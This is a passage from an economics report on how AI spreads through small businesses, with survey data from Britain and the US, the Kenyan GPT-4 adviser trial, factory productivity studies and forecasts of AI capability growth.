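Large firms are much more likely than micro-firms to use AI, but no more likely to use it extensively, a pattern not seen with ERP. A plausible reason is that a micro-firm needs only one or two enthusiastic people for AI to reach most of its work, while a large firm has to get hundreds using it. But managers judged for themselves what "extensively" meant, and those in large firms were much more likely to say they didn't know. ONS had only just introduced the question and calls the results early indications.

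### Workers who start on their own

A worker can start using a chatbot without waiting for the owner to decide, like the assistant who opens the bakery's Instagram account. In the American supplement, the share of firms whose workers used AI was five percentage points higher than the share that used it as a business, so at least 5% of all firms had not adopted AI but had workers who used it. The true share must be higher, because some firms had adopted AI without any workers using it in their tasks.

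In Britain, 55% of employees used AI for work or education in the spring of 2026, compared with 35% of firms with ten or more workers. That gap overstates how much workers use AI independently of their employers, because the first figure includes studying and self-employed people, and large firms, which use AI more, employ a large share of workers. The DSIT survey could not measure unofficial use because its interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology.

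When workers use AI on their own initiative, they avoid several obstacles. Nobody has to approve a budget, and the person who chooses the task usually knows it best. But the firm may learn little from what they do. If an assistant finds a good way to answer complaints with a chatbot and tells nobody, her colleagues carry on as before and the firm loses the method when she leaves. She may also paste customers' details into a free account that the firm would never have approved.

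The two kinds of adoption also seem to have different effects on jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms had cut employment because of AI. Cuts were more likely where firms used AI in more functions and invested more in it, but wider use in workers' tasks made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for those two factors. This fits the idea that a business changes when it reorganises around AI, not just when individuals work faster. However, the analysis can show only correlations.

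### Can AI do the reorganising?

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI might do some of the co-invention that used to need skilled people, and so speed up its own spread. With a website, for example, people had to write the product pages and connect the site to the inventory system.

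An agent might have helped the joinery firm that needed 1,600 hours to install ERP. It could compare the three customer lists, find that one hinge appears under three names, propose a single code for each part and write a program to move the data. If it did four-fifths of the 500 hours spent on data and settings, the total would fall by a quarter, to 1,200 hours. That would make ERP worthwhile for some more firms, but training and slow working would still take 1,100 hours.

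An agent could also make some reorganisation unnecessary. If a small supplier retypes its EDI orders because integrating the two systems costs too much, an agent could do the retyping and leave both systems as they are.

In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue the opposing case, that small and medium-sized companies can easily get access to a model but people who can fit one safely into the work are scarce. In their example, an agent checking an invoice has to find the purchase order, confirm that the goods arrived, compare the amounts and report any difference. Somebody must first give it access to each system, say which record counts when two disagree, and decide which differences are too small to matter. A supplier can't sell the firm this knowledge, because often only the bookkeeper has it.

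Koch and Wellbrock suggest giving agents more freedom in stages. An agent would start by searching and drafting without changing any records. It would then prepare bookings or payments for a person to approve, and only later handle routine cases alone, referring anything unusual to a person. This is sensible, but it means the firm's own staff must supervise the agent for some time before it saves them much work. The paper reports no new data, so how much work that supervision would take is unknown.

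Appel and colleagues, writing from the supplier's side, also suggest that complex uses depend on giving the model the right background information, and that some firms may need expensive work on their data first. In a small firm, much of that information is in the owner's head. Answering an agent's questions is easier than filling in a settings screen, but the owner has to find time to do it and may never have decided what rule the agent should follow.

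There is little evidence yet of what agents do in small firms. In the DSIT survey, 7% of firms using AI had agents, or about 1% of all firms surveyed. Agents have improved a lot since the survey interviews in early 2025, so those figures are a poor guide to current use. A trial that gave agents to randomly chosen small firms and recorded the hours their staff spent setting them up would be much more useful than another survey of firms' plans.

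### What firms say they gain

Most users say that AI helps. *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption* (Kelly, 2026) reports an Intuit survey in which 79% of British small businesses said AI had improved productivity. NatWest found that 83% of users in London and the South East reported gains in efficiency. *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes research by the British Chambers of Commerce that found AI saved time. The Chambers wants more government help for smaller firms.

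Fewer firms report higher revenue than higher productivity. In the DSIT survey, 75% of users said that AI had improved the productivity of their workforce, but only 12% had seen revenue increase, and 77% had seen no change. Both can be true, because a bookkeeper who finishes an hour early doesn't increase sales unless she spends that hour on something customers will pay for. Many people also overestimate how much time a new tool saves them, and few small firms measure the savings.

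Comparisons of users with non-users look more impressive. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) says that the companies spending most on AI have more than doubled their revenue since ChatGPT appeared, while those that spent nothing grew by 15%. Ramp, which sells company cards and spending software, drew on payments by more than 50,000 businesses.

Crediting AI with the difference would be a mistake. A technology start-up would probably have grown faster than a dental practice anyway, and a company whose revenue has doubled has more money to spend on AI. The US Census researchers also found that firms with broader AI use were doing better commercially, but those firms too may have been doing well before they used AI broadly. According to ONS, well-managed and innovative British firms are more likely to use AI, and such firms would probably outperform others with or without it.

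*Estimating the innovation benefits of first-mover and second-mover strategies* (Nafizah, Roper and Mole, 2024) used survey data on more than 6,000 British micro-businesses to examine how adopting AI and machine learning early, or after others had tried them, related to innovation. The large sample is valuable because most research on AI leaves out firms this small. But the study has the same problem, since an owner who likes new ideas will tend both to launch new products and to try AI. It also measures innovation, which need not bring higher profits.

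### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Random assignment avoids this problem. Otis, Clarke and colleagues used it in Kenya in 2023 for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 people with small businesses, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year.

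Half of the participants, chosen at random, received an adviser on WhatsApp powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to small Kenyan businesses. The others received an ordinary business guide, so that both groups would feel they had received help. Otis and colleagues then asked about sales and profits in four surveys, and 97% of participants answered all of them.

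On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.16. That rules out gains as large as the ones of around 0.5 in experiments on writing and customer support, but not the modest gains that ordinary business training sometimes brings.

The average hid a difference between weaker and stronger businesses. Among businesses that had been doing worse than the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among the stronger businesses, the adviser seems to have raised results by about 15%, but the margin of error runs from a slight loss to a gain of about 30%. The evidence that the adviser hurt weak businesses is therefore firmer than the evidence that it helped strong ones.

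The 2024 draft of the paper said weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no sign that the questions or the advice explained the difference, and points instead to which suggestions the owners followed. According to Columbia Business School, where David Holtz, one of the researchers, teaches, weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners tended to choose suggestions that suited their circumstances.

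Reasonable advice, such as to cut prices, can do harm. A food stall that sells 100 meals a day for $1 each, with ingredients costing 70 cents a meal, makes $30 a day. If it cuts the price to 90 cents, it has to sell 150 meals a day to make the same amount. An owner who knows that the stall's customers come from one nearby office with 110 workers will see that it can't sell that many.

The adviser almost completely removed the obstacles of price and technical skill. Holtz estimates that it cost only a few dollars per participant, and the owners were already familiar with WhatsApp. But they still needed the judgement to pick good advice, so the tool was least useful to those who most needed help. Similarly, in the Chinese training experiment, sellers in less developed regions gained less.

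The trial tested a 2023 model over a few months, and models have improved greatly since. A better one might ask how many people work in the office before suggesting a price cut. Its advice would still depend on what the owner told it, and the trial can't show how much of the gap better advice would close.

### Early losses in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), covers a very different use of AI, drawing on US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first. Among those that had adopted it before 2017, the survivors later grew faster. This pattern of early losses and later growth resembles the productivity J-curve.

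The losses fell mainly on older businesses. About a third of the losses at older plants came from dropping structured management practices, such as tracking production against targets. This suggests that AI does not replace good organisation. A plant that stops measuring its output may not notice that the new system is making things worse.

McElheran and colleagues tried to separate the effects of AI from those of the kind of firm that adopts it, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of users with non-users. The later gains are harder to interpret because they exclude the plants that failed. The study also concerns AI built into production, so its findings apply better to a small manufacturer installing machine vision than to an accountant using a chatbot, who may lose only a few hours if the tool works poorly.

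### Will organisations or capabilities set the pace?

The remaining obstacles are mostly human, such as choosing a use for AI, judging its results and agreeing on new ways of working. Researchers disagree about how long these obstacles will slow its spread.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine when the effects arrive. They also expect AI to pull further ahead on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Running a small business involves both checkable tasks, such as matching invoices to orders, and open-ended ones, such as deciding whether to open on Sundays. The Kenyan owners went wrong on the open-ended ones.

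British data give this view some support. AI models improved greatly between September 2023 and June 2026, but the average number of AI technologies per user in the ONS survey rose only from 1.4 to 1.6.

That average understates the progress of early users because it includes newcomers, and the share of firms using AI rose from about 12% to 35%. If the newcomers use 1.4 technologies each, as the first users did, and none of the first users stopped using AI, the first users now average about 2.0. The measure also counts a language model as one technology whether it writes an occasional email or handles every customer enquiry. Depth of use may therefore have grown more than the figures show, but it has clearly grown more slowly than the models have improved.

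The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI capabilities that would change the comparison with earlier digital technologies. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at nearly every task before 2028.

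A website or an ERP package is of no use to a firm until somebody decides how to use it. AI of the kind these forecasters describe could study a firm's records, find the work worth changing, and do most of it. The owner would not need to think of a use, and would have much less need to tell good advice from bad. Evidence from these earlier, passive tools would then be a poor guide to how fast small firms could change.

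The jump in AI use after ChatGPT gives the forecasters some support, because firms could start without reorganising first. But so far ChatGPT has had much less effect on the deeper uses than on getting started.

In the joinery firm, the disagreement is about the 1,100 hours of work that would remain after an agent had sorted out the data. Most of those hours could be saved if the joiner could say aloud that he had taken a box of hinges instead of having to learn a stock system. A capable enough AI might also work out from old invoices which customers usually get a discount. It could not decide for the owner whether they should keep getting it, or make the joiner willing to have every box of hinges recorded.
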